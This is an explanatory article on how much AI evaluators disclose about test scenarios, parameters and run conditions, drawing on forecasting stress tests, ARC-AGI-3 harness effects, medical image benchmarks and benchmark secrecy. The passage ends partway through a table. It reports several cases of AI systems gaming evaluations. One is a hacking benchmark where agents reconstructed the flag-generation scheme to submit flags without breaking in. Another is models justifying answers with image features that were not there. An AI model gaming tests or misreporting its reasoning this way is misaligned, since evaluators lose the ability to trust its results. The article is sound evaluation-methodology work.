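# Disclosing the Failure Scenarios and Stress Conditions Used to Test AI Systems

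## What an evaluation can disclose besides its data and scores

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system performs under conditions the tester chooses. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a system is ready for release, customers use them to choose between systems, and lawmakers have started to rely on them, notably in the EU's AI Act. Most evaluations reach the public as a dataset and a score, which leave out much of what the tester knows, such as which failures the test imitates, how severe it makes them, and what tools and memory the system had. People who build and use these tests disagree about how much of this information to publish.

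### Benchmarks and their known weaknesses

The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a research community usually picks the set as its shared way of comparing models.

Electricity grid operators, for example, need to predict the next day's demand hour by hour, and several kinds of AI model can do this. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, compared eight of them on five-year records from New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. The researchers trained the models on roughly the first three and a half years, tuned them on the next six months, and used the final year as the held-out test set. A held-out test set is kept out of the training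 data and, in stricter schemes, is also withheld from the developers.

The usual result of such a test is an average score. For demand forecasts it is often the mean absolute percentage error,

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

where $y_t$ is the actual demand in hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast, and $N$ the number of hours. Every hour counts equally, which is a problem. Imagine a forecaster that misses by 1% all year except during one three-day storm, when it misses by 30%. Its average over 8,760 hours is 1.24%, and it ranks above a rival that misses by a steady 1.3%, storm included.

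Storms also cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. Forecasting models with low error on held-out data were used during record heating demand, frozen power plants and simultaneous sensor outages, and the blackout lasted days. The COVID-19 lockdowns also caused distribution shift, and the errors of demand models grew to several times their normal size.

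Contamination can also make a score misleading. It means that the test items, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data or within its reach during the test. Kaljevic and colleagues checked for it by reading the lists of training data for the four pretrained models in their study, and to their knowledge none contained the test records. They could do this only because the developers had published the lists.

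Gaming means raising a test score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. In 2025, critics accused Meta of reporting Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the released version, as The Next Web recounts in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If forecasters are ranked by average error, a developer gains more by slightly reducing the error in thousands of ordinary hours than by fixing the errors during a storm.

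### Six layers of one test item

Ordinary test data seldom show how a forecasting model copes with a cold spell while the thermometers are out of action. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) tested a model on Texas demand for 2024 and 2025, a period with an Arctic outbreak and a December cold snap. They filled every gap in the weather record by linear interpolation, drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, so the test included cold weather but not missing readings.

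So the evaluator has to build the item. In an invented example, the forecaster receives a week of hourly demand and temperature for Texas and must predict the next 24 hours. The temperature falls steadily from 5 °C to −10 °C over the last twelve hours of that week and stays there through the following day. The temperature readings stop two hours into the fall, at 2.5 °C, but the demand readings keep arriving.

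The evaluator could publish as little as a list of scenario types, with one line for each, such as "cold spell with loss of temperature data." *R²Energy* (2026), a benchmark for renewable-energy forecasts, breaks its results down by type of extreme weather. In rainstorms, on one wind-power dataset, a physical baseline had an average error of 0.27, while some simple recurrent neural networks had about 0.15. An average across all weather would obscure that gap. A list also lets outsiders notice which scenarios are missing. For example, a test may cover a sensor that reports no temperature but not one that reports the wrong temperature.

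The code that generates stressed items contains much more detail than a list of scenario types. It turns an ordinary week into the stressed one, a procedure that Zhao and colleagues, who formally define such items, call the failure operator. For the cold spell, it must lower the temperature, delete the readings and, less obviously, raise the demand that counts as the right answer, because people heat their homes. Abubakkar and colleagues use a curve for Texas on which demand below 18.5 °C equals $47.2T^2 - 1560.6T + 51{,}230$ megawatts at temperature $T$. That gives about 44,600 megawatts at 5 °C and 71,600 at −10 °C. An operator that lowered the temperature but left demand unchanged would penalise the forecasters that correctly predicted the rise in demand. Readers could catch this mistake from the code or a very careful description of it, but not from the list.

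The evaluator can also disclose the scenario parameters, which are the numbers fed into that code for each item, such as a fall of 15 °C over twelve hours or an outage that starts in hour three and lasts ten hours. The evaluator may condense them into a severity level, say four on a scale of five. Kaljevic and colleagues published a simple version of these parameters. They added random noise, scaled by a factor λ, to the next day's weather data. A λ of 0 corresponds to perfect foresight and 1 to the typical error of a basic statistical forecast. On the New England data at λ = 0, a fine-tuned version of Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, had an error of 1.67%, compared with 1.91% for TimesNet, a model trained from scratch. TimesNet was more accurate at λ = 1, with an error of 2.19% to Chronos-2's 2.46%, and at λ = 5, with 5.17% to 7.29%. Averaging the four noise settings would have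 favored TimesNet, 2.8% to 3.3%, and led an operator with good weather forecasts to choose the less accurate model for its conditions.

The items are the actual columns of numbers, with the answers. Testers keep this layer secret most often. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, publishes some of its tasks and withholds the rest because, as its testing policy puts it, "the test taker must not know what the test will be." Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives state-of-the-art scores only on the withheld tasks, to limit overfitting and contamination.

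Run conditions describe how the test was carried out. For a language model, they include the prompts, the tools, network access, limits on time or tokens, and whether safeguards were on. For a forecasting model, the main condition is what other data it receives. On the unnamed utility's data, Kaljevic and colleagues measured an error of 2.69% for fine-tuned Chronos-2 without the next day's temperature and 1.99% with it. The effect could be larger in the cold-spell item. If the software around the model supplies a weather forecast for the next day, the outage hardly matters. If the software interpolates across the gap, it may use a reading taken after the forecast was due, which would remove the stress even though all the published parameters still describe it.

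An evaluation can also disclose the observed failures and, for systems that act or converse, the transcripts. The curve for Texas puts demand at 2.5 °C near 47,600 megawatts. A forecast that stays at that level all day suggests that the model carried the last temperature reading forward and fell short by 24,000 megawatts. A forecast that climbs late suggests that the model inferred the cold from rising demand. The two models might have similar average errors but would need different repairs.

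Disclosing some of these layers can reveal others. Anyone who has the original Texas data, the code and the parameters can rebuild the item, and can do so exactly if the code uses no hidden random numbers. An evaluator who publishes all three has therefore effectively disclosed the items, even if the items themselves are withheld. A full transcript usually contains the item too.

### One model, two harnesses

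Run conditions may look like the dullest of the six. In September 2026 they accounted for a difference of 37 percentage points.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares its performance with a human baseline. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published two headline results on the same day and the same withheld games: 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference lay mainly in the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives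 the scores at every level of reasoning effort, and the last column here subtracts one from the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels as well as different setups, with 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The gap is 36 points when both setups use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still beat the best Standard result by 34 points.

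OpenAI had described the likely mechanism five weeks earlier, for the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its staff examined the model's attempts at the games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and its headline comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two settings. ARC Prize's own runs are stronger evidence that the harness matters this much, but ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the three-point gap between 96.7% and 99.9% is weak evidence of a real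 difference.

Both figures are accurate. ARC Prize uses one to compare models from different companies on the same minimal interface, and the other to show how well one model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The figures became misleading when people repeated them without naming the harness. The Next Web traced a widely repeated comparison, which had also appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but it is not close to perfect.

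Publishing run conditions lets outsiders check the tester as well. ARC Prize's policy caps a run on the withheld games at $10,000, but all twelve runs in the table cost more, from about $17,000 to about $50,000. There may be a good reason for the exception, and readers can ask about it because ARC Prize publishes both the cap and the costs. It also publishes the harness code and each model's settings, all without releasing the withheld games, so a tester can disclose run conditions while keeping test items private.

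### Datasheets and model cards

The idea of publishing test conditions is older than these models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed it from electronics, where even a cheap capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The paper proposed that dataset creators provide a similar document, stating what information is missing and why, what errors and noise the dataset contains, how they recommend splitting it, and how they processed missing values. Stating how missing values were processed would reveal the interpolated gaps in a weather record.

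Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) made the companion proposal for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests. They asked developers to include challenging cases in the test data and to report results separately for different groups of people, instruments and environments, such as poor light for a face detector. They also conceded that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in.

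*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the proposals for datasheets and model cards each have more than 2,000 citations, and that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face has adopted model cards. But a datasheet covers a whole dataset and a model card a whole model, and neither was designed to record details of a single test item, such as how long the thermometers gave no readings. Zhao and colleagues find that even this broader reporting remains rare in forecasting benchmarks.

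### What is in dispute

People disagree about whether publishing the finer layers would do more good than harm. In the cold-spell item, for example, a developer who knows that the test uses ten-hour outages can train on them, and the score will rise whether or not the model handles a thirty-hour outage any better. The dispute about gaming is over how often developers do this and whether secrecy prevents it.

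Keeping a test secret can also hide its faults. If a stress-test operator simulates a cold spell by lowering temperature readings without raising heating use, and only its makers can inspect it, the test would rank forecasters wrongly for years. People disagree about how many such faults stay hidden and whether a few trusted reviewers would find them.

The remaining dispute concerns the risk that disclosure helps attackers. A table showing which sensor outages, in which weather, produce errors of 24,000 megawatts would help a grid engineer decide what to repair, but it would also help a saboteur choose which weather stations to disable and when.

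## The case for releasing the scenario with every test item

Zhao and colleagues make the fullest case for release in an October 2026 position paper. They argue that a forecasting benchmark should publish, with every test item, the parameters of the failure that the item imitates and a measure of its severity. The paper contains definitions and arguments but no experiment, so the evidence for and against the proposal has to come from other work, including tests of forecasters, robots and models that answer medical questions.

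### A test item in five parts

An ordinary forecasting benchmark consists of pairs: a history $X$, such as a week of demand and temperature, and the future $Y$ that followed it. The score of a forecaster $\hat f$ is its average loss over the test data,

$$\text{eval}(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\left[\ell(\hat f(X),Y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of one forecast. According to Zhao and colleagues, benchmark designers have kept to this formula for about fifteen years. They added more kinds of data, separated training from test data more strictly, and lately conceded that pretrained models may have seen the test data, but they went on ranking models by an average.

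The proposed replacement is an item with five parts,

$$(\tilde X,\ \tilde Y,\ \Theta,\ \phi,\ \delta),\qquad \tilde X=\phi(X;\Theta),\qquad \delta=\kappa(\Theta)$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the stressed history and $\tilde Y$ the target that goes with it. $\Theta$ stands for the scenario parameters, $\phi$ for the failure operator and $\delta$ for the severity level, which a function $\kappa$ computes from the parameters. In the Texas cold spell, $\Theta$ holds the size and length of the temperature fall and the timing of the outage. The score then depends on the conditions:

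$$\text{eval}(\hat f,\Theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat f(\tilde X),\tilde Y)\mid\Theta\right]$$

The vertical bar means "given", so this is the expected error among items with those parameters. An evaluator can still average over all conditions, but readers can recover the error for each condition.

The definition is incomplete because the operator acts only on the history, but a cold spell has to change the target too. Zhao and colleagues allow the target to change but give no rule for changing it.

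### Two forecasters with the same average

Suppose an evaluator tests forecasters A and B on equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe items and finds these errors:

| Severity level | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 | 10 |
| Moderate | 9 | 10 |
| Severe | 13 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

A leaderboard of averages would rank A and B equally. If the evaluator labels each item by severity, readers can see that A is more accurate than B in mild and moderate conditions but less accurate in severe ones. They can also reweight the levels to match their own conditions. If severe conditions make up 5% of a utility's hours and the rest divide evenly between mild and moderate, the utility should expect an error of about 8.7 from A and 10 from B. A has the lower expected error until severe conditions reach a third of all hours. But a utility with only enough spare generation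 to cover an error of 12 might choose B, because A's error of 13 in severe conditions would exceed that reserve.

An evaluator could supply that much in a three-row table and keep every item's label private. Parameters for each item become useful when the severity levels are too coarse. Suppose A's error is 9 on half of the severe items, which combine deep cold with a short sensor outage, and 17 on the other half, which combine milder cold with a long outage. The average is still 13 and every item is labeled severe, so only $\Theta$ separates the two groups. The utility should then install a backup thermometer before paying for more training on cold weather. An outside engineer with the items and their parameters could find this split even if the evaluator had never looked for it.

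### What counts as a scenario parameter

Zhao and colleagues set four requirements for $\Theta$. One, which they call semantic interpretability, is that an expert in the field must recognise each parameter as a real quantity. The length of an outage qualifies, but the step size of a mathematical attack on the model does not.

Compositionality means that parameters can be combined. If the temperature drop and the outage have separate settings, the evaluator can pair any drop with any outage without designing each pair separately. The evaluator can also publish what the parameters mean while withholding some of the combinations.

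Causal grounding requires a mechanism instead of a statistical summary such as "each thermometer has a 5% chance of failing in any hour." For example, the scenario could specify that thermometers fail after two hours of icing and recover after a thaw. Readings would then be missing in the hours when the forecaster most needs them.

The remaining requirement, difficulty controllability, is that severity rises steadily and predictably with the parameters. This is hard to achieve with a single scale, because whoever chooses $\kappa$ has to rank scenarios in the same order for every model. A ten-hour outage in mild cold may be harder than a two-hour outage in deep cold for a forecaster that relies on temperature, and easier for one that relies on recent demand.

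The same three researchers and two colleagues had already tried to build such a scale in *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting benchmark from June. They compute severity as a weighted sum of four terms. For a lasting change in demand, the terms are the size of the change, the amount of missing data, how close the change is to the forecast, and how closely the gaps in the data coincide with the change. The median error rose at each of five severity levels for every type of fault, but individual models did not always follow this pattern. The mean squared error of one convolutional network fell from 14.1 at level four to 10.5 at level five. A severity label of this kind is therefore a fair guide to how the typical model will perform, but a weaker one for any particular model.

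### Four families and six principles

Zhao and colleagues sort failures by whether they pass or last, and by whether they involve one variable or several. The examples here apply their scheme to the electricity grid:

| | One variable | Several variables |
|---|---|---|
| Passing event | Local shock: one meter briefly reports a spike | Dependency fracture: each series looks normal, but demand stops following temperature for an afternoon |
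| Lasting change | Regime transition: a lockdown changes the daily demand pattern while some readings go missing | Cascading failure: a drifting sensor corrupts other readings and the decisions that depend on them |

Zhao and colleagues describe the four families as a minimum. A benchmark without lasting changes, for example, can't distinguish a model that recovers after a shock from one that never adjusts to new conditions. The boundaries between families are less firm than the table suggests, and a family name alone would describe the cold spell poorly. It passes within days and affects both temperature and demand, but it also includes missing readings, which the paper places under regime transitions.

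The six design principles turn the framework into rules for evaluators. The most contested is to expose scenario parameters, which means releasing every test item with its $\Theta$ and $\delta$. The other five are to cover all four families, build each family at several severity levels, set changes in the world separately from faults in the measurements, start from real or simulated sequences, and break results down by family, parameter and severity.

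An evaluator could follow those five rules and publish only tables of results. The case for releasing the parameters therefore depends on what outsiders can do with them that they can't do with the tables.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Most robustness tests for forecasters add random noise, delete readings at random, or search for the small change to the input that does the most damage. Zhao and colleagues argue that adding more noise will never reproduce a structured failure. Independent noise gives each hour in each series an unrelated error, so errors can't build up, peak and fade together, and a fault in one series can't spread to another. The main setting in a search for the most damaging change is a mathematical limit on the size of the change, which isn't something a grid engineer can look for in a substation.

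An explicit failure operator gives each test item a cause, and the parameters record it. This is a reason to build tests with operators and keep the parameters on file. It is also a reason to publish them when the people who could repair the fault, such as the model's developer or the owner of the sensors, don't work for the evaluator.

Repeated tests can show how much the parameters explain, as they did in a large study of robot navigation. In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot driving through five indoor maps. They generated 5,480 scenario variants by changing the routes, obstacles, sensor noise, lost sensor messages and software settings, and ran each variant 20 times. The conditions are the likely cause when a variant fails every time, but chance plays a larger part when it fails only three times in twenty.

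In the safety tests, a run failed if the robot came too close to an obstacle. About 39% of runs failed, and 94% of those failures came from variants in which all 20 runs failed. These variants typically had many obstacles or a moving one. In the other variants, the robot passed 96% of its runs. If every run had independently carried the same 39% risk of failure, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been about six in a billion. The overall success rate of 61% therefore doesn't describe the robot's performance in either group of variants.

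Failures were less consistent in the robustness tests, in which Pasch and colleagues degraded the robot's laser scanner and counted a run as a failure if the robot's accumulated error in estimating its position exceeded 0.3 m. About 17% of runs failed, and only 33% of those failures came from variants that failed every time. The conditions may explain more of the failures than the 33% suggests, because that figure excludes variants that failed, say, 15 times in 20. Even so, a list of parameters would help an engineer predict the safety failures far better than the robustness failures.

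The 94% figure also depends on the experimenters' choices. The safety set had 1,872 variants run 20 times each, or 37,440 runs, but the reported passes and failures add up to 25,966. The difference is presumably the runs that Pasch and colleagues excluded because the robot failed to start. They also used a strict safety distance, measured from the centre of an obstacle with an allowance for the distance to its corner, so a robot that passed 20 cm from the flat side of a static cube would fail. Some variants may have been close to impossible under that rule. Because Pasch and colleagues released the processed data, other roboticists can apply a different rule. The study covers one robot in simulation, and comparison with real drives remains future work.

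### When a model may have seen the test data

Contamination is hard to rule out for foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then apply to new series, often without further training. The training data frequently come from the same public archives as the tests.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that unintentionally tested three time series foundation models on datasets they had been trained on. On those datasets, the paper reports, the models with prior exposure had errors 47% to 184% lower than the best models without it. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the percentages are presumably relative to the exposed model's smaller error, which would make the best unexposed model's error about 1.5 to 2.8 times as large. On the other datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

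Zhao and colleagues propose building the stressed items at the time of the test. A model may have trained on the original week in Texas, but it won't have trained on that week with this particular cold spell and outage. This is a stronger argument for failure operators than for publication, because once the evaluator releases a scenario, developers can train on it and the next test needs different parameters.

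The protection from contamination is also partial when the stress leaves the target unchanged. If the operator only deletes thermometer readings, the right answer is still the demand that Texas recorded the next day. A model that had memorised the records could recognise the week from the intact demand readings and recall what followed. The results in TS-Fault, where the target never changes, show no sign that the models overcame the faults by recalling the answers. On a widely used electricity dataset, faults made the average error of the foundation model TimesFM about 2,090 times as large. But an evaluator who wants protection from contamination would do better with scenarios that also change the answer.

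### Matching a test to its use

A grid operator has to decide how much spare generation to hold and when to overrule a forecast. Zhao and colleagues argue that average error helps little with these decisions because the damaging cases are rare. Operators and regulators think of those cases as heat waves, drifting sensors or sudden changes in demand. They can use test results described in these terms to make decisions, but would first have to translate results given as the variance of random noise.

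Evaluators of general-purpose AI systems describe a similar problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test settings. If so, users need to know those settings to judge whether their own case is similar. NPR also reported that system cards, the documents developers publish with new models, can contain few details of how the developers got their results.

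Medicine provides a measured example. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with medical images. Two of the benchmarks take their names from the journals NEJM and JAMA. The researchers changed the questions in several ways and measured accuracy again. For GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study, the results were as follows:

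| Change to the questions | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove images, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove images, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove images from NEJM questions that need them | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the answer options, without images | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the answer options, with images | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, without images | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
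| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, with images | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap in an image that makes another option correct | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Clinicians had agreed that the 175 questions were unanswerable without the image, so a model without it should score about 20% by guessing among five options. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, which is too high for luck on that many questions. Its score fell to 20% when the researchers removed the familiar wrong options, which suggests that it had been using the set of options as a clue. The shuffling results are much weaker evidence, since the score fell by ten questions (5.7 points) without images and rose by eight with them. The image swap caused a large drop, although Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

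They also asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. In some of the explanations, models justified correct answers with features that were not in the image.

Readers can misinterpret a score if the test condition isn't reported with it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions with missing images, the lowest of the group, because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the best response to a doctor who forgot to attach a scan, but a reader who didn't know the images were missing would take the 3.4% as a sign of poor performance.

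The study supports labels on individual questions, although Gu and colleagues ask only for a description of the reasoning and image-reading that each benchmark as a whole demands. They had clinicians rate several benchmarks on ten such criteria, and the ratings put JAMA among those that models can largely solve from text. The ratings don't show which NEJM questions need the image, so the researchers had to select them by hand. If each question had a published label, any hospital could have compared GPT-5's 80.9% on the wider set with its 66.3% on the questions that depend on reading an image. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but a hospital would need the same labels to find out.

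### A forecasting benchmark that releases its parameters

TS-Fault comes closest to testing the proposal in its own field. Zhao and colleagues released the fault generators and the test items with their $\Theta$ and $\delta$. They tested 21 models on six datasets covering energy, electricity load and weather. The models ranged from a naive forecast that repeats the last reading to three foundation models. Each model forecast the same 96 steps twice, once from a clean history and once from a faulty one.

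The results depended heavily on whether a fault was temporary or lasting. Temporary faults raised no model's typical error by more than 18% and left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92 between clean and faulty conditions. (A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.) Under lasting changes, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.06. All 884 cases in which a model's error grew at least tenfold involved lasting changes. An ordinary leaderboard was therefore a good guide to only half of the scenarios, and a single robustness score would not show this.

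The paper's main claim is stronger and holds up less well. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.54 between accuracy on clean data and robustness, and they warn that choosing the most accurate model can be worse than choosing at random. But they measure robustness as the median percentage increase in error, which puts accurate models at a disadvantage because the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a small error. If the models are ranked instead by their average error on faulty data, using the paper's figures, the correlation with the clean ranking is about 0.05. Clean accuracy then looks uninformative rather than misleading. The naive forecast ranks fourth of 21 on the first measure and eighteenth on the second. Readers can make this comparison only because the paper reports each model's results in detail.

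### The objection that larger models will solve the problem

Zhao and colleagues argue that the failures that matter are new ones. They are replying to researchers who expect the problem to disappear as training collections grow to trillions of data points, because foundation models will then have been trained on enough storms, lockdowns and blackouts to cope with the next one. Zhao and colleagues add that a good result on a past storm can't show whether the model learned how storms affect demand or memorised that storm.

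Measurements so far give the optimists little support. In TS-Fault, the three foundation models had the largest average errors on faulty data, even though TimesFM was the second most accurate model on clean data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the other models had trained on each dataset and the foundation models had not. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested the newer Chronos-2 on four datasets with eight sensor faults, such as drift, stuck readings and missing data. On two datasets, its error grew by a larger factor in its worst scenario than any other model's. On the other two, it held up better than most, but its forecasts on clean data were no more accurate than repeating the last reading. Chronos-2 also lost its lead in noise tests by Kaljevic and colleagues as the weather data got worse.

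None of these studies compares small and large versions of the same model, so they don't show whether scale helps. It probably helps with failures that recur. Another Arctic outbreak in Texas will resemble the earlier ones in many respects, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they define the important failures as new. But they are right that even if scale helps, someone would still have to show that the larger model copes with long outages and deep cold, and a single average can't show that.

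### The objection that synthetic failures are unreal

Critics worry that researchers will test models on failures that exist only in their code, and would rather build benchmarks from documented incidents. Zhao and colleagues answer that a test is realistic if it preserves the structure of a real failure, wherever the numbers come from. They point to driving research, where testers routinely generate scenarios from parameters. Historical records often lack the cause of the event, and serious failures are too rare to provide many examples of each kind.

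This is a good answer only when the structure is right, and their own benchmark shows how easily it goes wrong. To simulate a lasting change, TS-Fault rewrites the recent history with a new trend and rhythm but keeps the original future as the correct answer. A forecaster that carried the change forward would score worse than one that ignored it, even though it would be right in a real lockdown. LSTM, an older type of neural network, had an average error of 0.77 at the mildest level and 0.79 at the most severe, which may mean that it is robust or that it gives little weight to recent data. Windmann and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving changes in the underlying process out of their scores, since those changes would require a different target.

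Researchers also choose how severe a synthetic failure is. Windmann and colleagues found that the worst fault multiplied the error of a forecast that repeats the last reading by 1.3 on wind-turbine data. In TS-Fault, the average multiple for the same method was 106. The datasets differ, but much of the gap must come from how far each team pushed the readings from their normal values. Windmann and colleagues say they set their severity limits to allow comparison across datasets and did not estimate them from faults in the field. They advise users to check the results against recorded faults from the system they plan to run.

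Critics are right that synthetic tests can't establish how often or how badly a model will fail in practice. Zhao and colleagues say that shared catalogues of scenarios, calibrated to documented failures, still need to be built. Until they are, each user has to compare the test scenarios with real failures, and a severity label such as "four out of five" doesn't give enough detail to do that. With the scenario's parameters, a utility could look up the longest thermometer outage in its maintenance records and set aside test items with much longer outages.

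## The case for keeping test scenarios secret

The case for secrecy rests on the risk that developers will train on published scenarios, and on the fact that publication is irreversible. If a test's parameters were detailed enough for a utility to compare the test with its own sensor outages, a developer would also be able to see which outages to train on. Nobody can remove a scenario from other people's training data after its release, whereas an evaluator who withholds it can still publish it later.

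### Why ARC Prize and Epoch AI withhold their tests

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give every test taker, human or machine, the same unfamiliar task, so that "no one is benefited by having additional information, context, strategy, or answers." That means withholding more than the answers, since a description of the kind of puzzle to expect would help with strategy. When ARC Prize introduced its verified scores, it gave the related reason that results on hidden tasks "reflect generalization rather than overfitting to public tasks." Overfitting means learning particular examples so closely that the learning doesn't carry over to new ones.

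ARC Prize withholds two sets of tasks. To test a commercial model, it has to send the semi-private tasks to the company's servers. It forbids companies to keep any of the data, but concedes that some tasks may leak over time, and it replaces the whole benchmark roughly once a year. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition. It publishes the public tasks along with the models' outputs, running times and costs on them, results from human players, and replays of individual ARC-AGI-3 runs.

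Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, in which a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that 12 of the 338 problems are public. Epoch AI also publishes the full prompt, the code, and logs of models' attempts at the public problems. Readers can learn, for example, that a model may run Python programs, must answer in its next message once it has used 660,000 tokens, and is stopped at one million.

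*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* announced a holdout of 50 problems that would let the institute test models on "solutions no AI developer has access to." This secrecy is narrower than ARC Prize's because OpenAI, which commissioned the problems, would receive the 50 problem statements without the solutions. It could still practise on similar problems or try to solve these.

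The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also have no answer key to leak, because no mathematician has solved them. A computer can still check proposed solutions. The institute concedes that this design favours relatively concrete problems over work such as building a theory.

### How publication can spoil a test

Developers of large models collect text, code and data from the public web, and their collections will include a released test unless someone filters it out. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, even if the developer never noticed the test in the training data. Scenario descriptions can leak in the same way. If a benchmark's documentation states that its cold spells always end at −10 °C, a language model trained on it can fill in the missing temperatures. Anyone can also use a released scenario generator to make thousands of similar weeks of data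 and post them to the archives from which forecasting models learn.

ARC Prize has found signs of this with the format of its puzzles. ARC tasks are grids of numbers that stand for colours, and the test software doesn't tell the model which number means which colour. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still used the correct colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3. The foundation concluded that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material and that this familiarity probably helps models with the private tasks, which resemble the public ones, but it couldn't measure how much. The correct colours show that the model knew the format, which ARC Prize publishes on purpose, but they aren't evidence that private tasks leaked.

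Developers can also tune a model to conditions they know. Suppose a developer finds out that every cold spell in the Texas test ends at −10 °C and trains a forecaster on thousands of generated weeks that follow the same pattern. Whenever thermometers fail during a steep fall in temperature, the forecaster predicts that the next day's demand will be about 71,600 megawatts, and it scores almost perfectly on the test. If thermometers failed in a real cold spell and the temperature settled at 0 °C, demand would be near 51,200 megawatts, so the forecast would be about 20,000 too high. A forecaster that just carried forward the last reading of 2.5 °C would miss by about 3,600.

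The harm depends on how narrow the published conditions are. If the generator covered the full range of real cold spells, training on its output would be good preparation. But developers tune prompts and settings as well as models, and Cruz and Aji (2026) argue in *LLM Olympiad* that even a benchmark with both public and private sets is vulnerable, because developers can over-optimise for its type of task.

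A model may also find the answer while it takes the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI ran AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. To prove it has broken into a target, an agent submits a flag, a secret string stored there. Within hours, agents had worked out the scheme that generates the flags, so they could produce one for any task without breaking in. OpenAI later said the scheme could be recovered from the benchmark's published code.

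This is the clearest evidence that a published generator can reveal answers even when the evaluator keeps them secret. It is only one incident, and nobody has established whether it changed any reported score. Adding a secret random number to the scheme would probably have prevented it and allowed the evaluator to publish the rest of the code.

Forecasting tests have a similar weakness. The public Texas records and the code for the cold-spell item give an agent with web access most of what it needs to rebuild the answer. If the temperature drops came from a short published list, the agent would have only a few candidates to choose from.

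### What each defence leaves open

Evaluators have several defences against these leaks. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to the defence that each one defeats:

- Direct contamination means that the model has trained on the test item, in any wording.
- Derivative contamination means that it has trained on the item's source, such as the published case report behind a medical question.
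- Temporal contamination means that it has trained on the outcome of the event it is supposed to predict.
- Distributional contamination means that it has seen so many similar items that it can rely on the pattern.
- Acquired contamination means that it obtains the answer during the test.

The common defences each stop some of these and miss others:

| Defence | What it prevents | What defeats it |
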